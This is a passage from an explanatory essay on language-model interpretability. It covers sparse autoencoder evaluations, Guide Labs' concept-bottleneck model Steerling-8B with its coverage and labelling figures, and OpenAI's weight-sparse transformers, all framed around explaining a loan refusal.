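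Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the directions. They fixed the encoder at random values, fixed the directions at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They trained these versions and the ordinary ones on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The scores were very close:

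| Test | Handicapped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The experiment shows that these tests barely distinguish an ordinary autoencoder from one that could not freely learn its features, so a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right ones. It doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing. Even the handicapped versions learned something, because only part of each was fixed or restricted. In the version with restricted movement, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space are nearly always close to a right angle apart, so a turn of 37 degrees can bring a direction much closer to a real feature.

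Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison in which autoencoders sometimes scored similarly whether they were trained on real language models or on networks with random weights. This resembles the earlier test in which scrambling image classifiers hardly changed some saliency maps.

Changing a feature and observing the output can also mislead, though it might seem more convincing. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case where researchers edited a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the concept into the inactive part and changed the answer by a route that the unedited model did not use. An auditor could switch off a "missed payments" feature, see a refusal become an approval, and wrongly conclude that the feature had caused the refusal.

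Sparse autoencoders can be useful without answering the applicant's question, because a feature that helps control a model's behaviour may not be the reason for a refusal. According to the survey, a reusable list of features can help people discover patterns they had not thought to look for. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can also outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, but the evidence is mixed. In one test of controlling the language a model writes in, a simple direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder version scored 42.3, although differences in how the researchers set up the two methods may account for some of the gap.

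Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Neurons are also part of the original model, so they can't be artifacts of a second network. People still have to establish what each neuron does and whether it affected a particular answer.

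### Putting named concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs instead built the explanation into a language model called Steerling-8B. Its team placed a layer of concepts between the main network and the final scores for each token, much like the concept bottlenecks used for images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper, gives the score for a token y as a sum:

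score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Each k is the strength of a concept with a human label, and K is that concept's direction. W_y is the direction for token y, and the dot product measures how much the concept raises or lowers that token's score. The u and U terms do the same for concepts the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is the part of the network's internal state that the concepts do not reproduce. Because the last step only adds these terms, anyone with the model can calculate each concept's contribution exactly.

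The paper defines inherent interpretability by five conditions, and Steerling has a design feature meant to satisfy each:

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output | Scores pass through the concept layer |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what an intervention will do, within a stated tolerance | Contributions add up to the score |
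| Validity | The interventions resemble cases the model met in training | Training often hides tokens, so a missing word is familiar |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the concept | Training text carries concept labels |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Training discourages reliance on the remainder |

This definition is unusually specific, and a developer can test each condition. But it doesn't set the tolerance or the required share, so a model could satisfy it with a share that most people would consider far too small.

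Steerling's own figures for coverage include both labelled and unlabelled concepts. The paper reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, and 89.3% after the team trained the model to follow instructions. But the model has about three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones. Suppose the labelled concepts add 1 point to the score for "refuse", the unlabelled ones add 7, and the remainder adds 1. Concepts would account for 89% of the score, but a person could name the reasons for only 11% of it. The paper notes that removing the remainder would raise the coverage figure to 100% by construction, but the team kept the remainder because the model was clearly less capable without it.

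The exact sum also begins late in the calculation. Suppose Steerling recommended refusing the applicant and the largest contribution came from a concept labelled "credit risk". The sum would show how far "credit risk" raised the score for "refuse", but not why the model found so much credit risk in her application. The layers that read the application all come before the concepts, and the paper does not claim that people can understand those layers.

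Steerling offers two other explanations that might help with this. One retrieves passages from the training data that resemble the output, but the paper makes clear that this similarity doesn't show a passage influenced the model. The other uses Integrated Gradients to measure the importance of each word in the input, with a hidden token as the baseline. This baseline is more meaningful than a row of zeros because hidden tokens appeared throughout Steerling's training. But the method averages over mixtures that are part hidden token and part real word, which did not appear in training. Because of the earlier proof, such attributions still shouldn't be read as predictions of what a change would do, even with a familiar baseline.

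### Who decides what a concept means?

Guide Labs needed far more concept annotations than people could write by hand, so it split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag them. The team then grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 labels, most of them for subject matter and a few for features such as tone or references to demographic groups. A smaller model then applied the labels to the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

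The labels it applied were often only loosely related to the text. Another language model rated their relevance at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team counted a 2 as a success in order to miss as few concepts as possible. That is reasonable for large-scale training, but an applicant would expect the reasons in a letter to be more relevant.

The team also tested the labels with people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the labels. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and nothing coherent in 17%. In a second test, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The labels therefore seem to be good names for groups of texts, but the matching variable inside Steerling may still contain more than its label describes.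 The team acknowledges this possibility, known as leakage, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

A better test of the labels is to strengthen a concept and see whether Steerling writes about it. After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to this strengthening. On a test that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads, its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the extra training.

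### What the concept layer cost

To test whether the concept layer makes a model perform worse, Guide Labs trained two types of small language model, with and without the layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. According to the paper, the layer shifted the relationship between computing power and performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The layer also takes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about 4% of Steerling.

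The matched pairs are the paper's best evidence on how much the concept layer hurts performance, but they are small models. The team acknowledges that the layer takes up so much of the smallest ones that it holds them back, which can make improvement with size look faster than it is. Using the small models, the team predicted an error of 2.61 for the full-sized model, Steerling. The actual error was 2.72, slightly worse than predicted but still quite close.

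The measures of interpretability also improved with scale, but whether one of them beat expectations depends on the formula used to predict it. The team measured the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better. Steerling's overlap was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based only on computing power but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that considered model size and training data separately. The second formula had fitted the small models better. After instruction training, the overlap rose to 2.86.

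Guide Labs claims that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. On seven tests, the version without instruction training averaged 51.6, about 11% below the 57.8 average of six competitors. It scored higher than two older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but well below the best competitor, OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3. The claim doesn't extend to the version that follows instructions, which a lender would be more likely to use. That version averaged 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of five competitors.

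Since the competitors had more computing power and different training data, these comparisons cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Measuring that effect would require training a model of Steerling's size in the same way but without the layer. The layer might turn out to reduce performance by less than the current gap, because part of the gap may come from Guide Labs having less computing power.

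Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result. The paper describes a product that offers Steerling to users, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a software developer's account of trying the model, reports that the company had raised $9 million. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, also led the earlier study of saliency maps, so he knows how explanations can fail. The model is publicly available, and Classmethod's developer ran it on a local machine. But running the model doesn't test whether its explanations are faithful, and there seems to be no published independent test of that.

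One outside criticism, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trained the model to match the labels people later use to inspect it, which might make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. OpenAI keeps graders from seeing the chain of thought because of the same worry. The objection is partly mistaken, because Steerling's concepts are terms in the sum that produces each score, so they do affect the output. It is stronger against the labels, since training a concept to match its label does not rule out leakage.

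### Models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI has tried a design that focuses on the calculation rather than the vocabulary. In an ordinary language model, nearly every unit connects to many others, so it is very hard to trace what produced an output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which removes the corresponding connections. The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of parts that can perform a particular task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

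The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable prediction error. When the researchers disabled only the few parts in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. A circuit is stronger evidence about how a model works than a list of active features, because it covers the route from the input to the output.

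*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison. The other weights are zero, so they do nothing and need no explanation.

These circuits cover simple behaviours, and a complete account of how a model matches quotation marks would not help anyone explain a loan refusal. The circuits also come without labels, so people have to work out what each part means. Steerling, by contrast, labels the end of the calculation but does not show the steps that led to it. Neither design would let a lender trace a refusal from the words of an application to the decision in terms the applicant could check.

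OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert the activations of an existing ordinary model into those of the sparse one and back. Researchers could then use the sparse model to study the ordinary one. But, as with any model used to explain another, the two might produce similar outputs in different ways.

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the language model decide. It could use the model to read an applicant's documents and record only whether she has missed a payment, whether her debts are high and whether her credit history is short. The loan formula would then calculate her risk. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the documents, but the applicant could compare its three answers with her own records and check the formula's calculation by hand.
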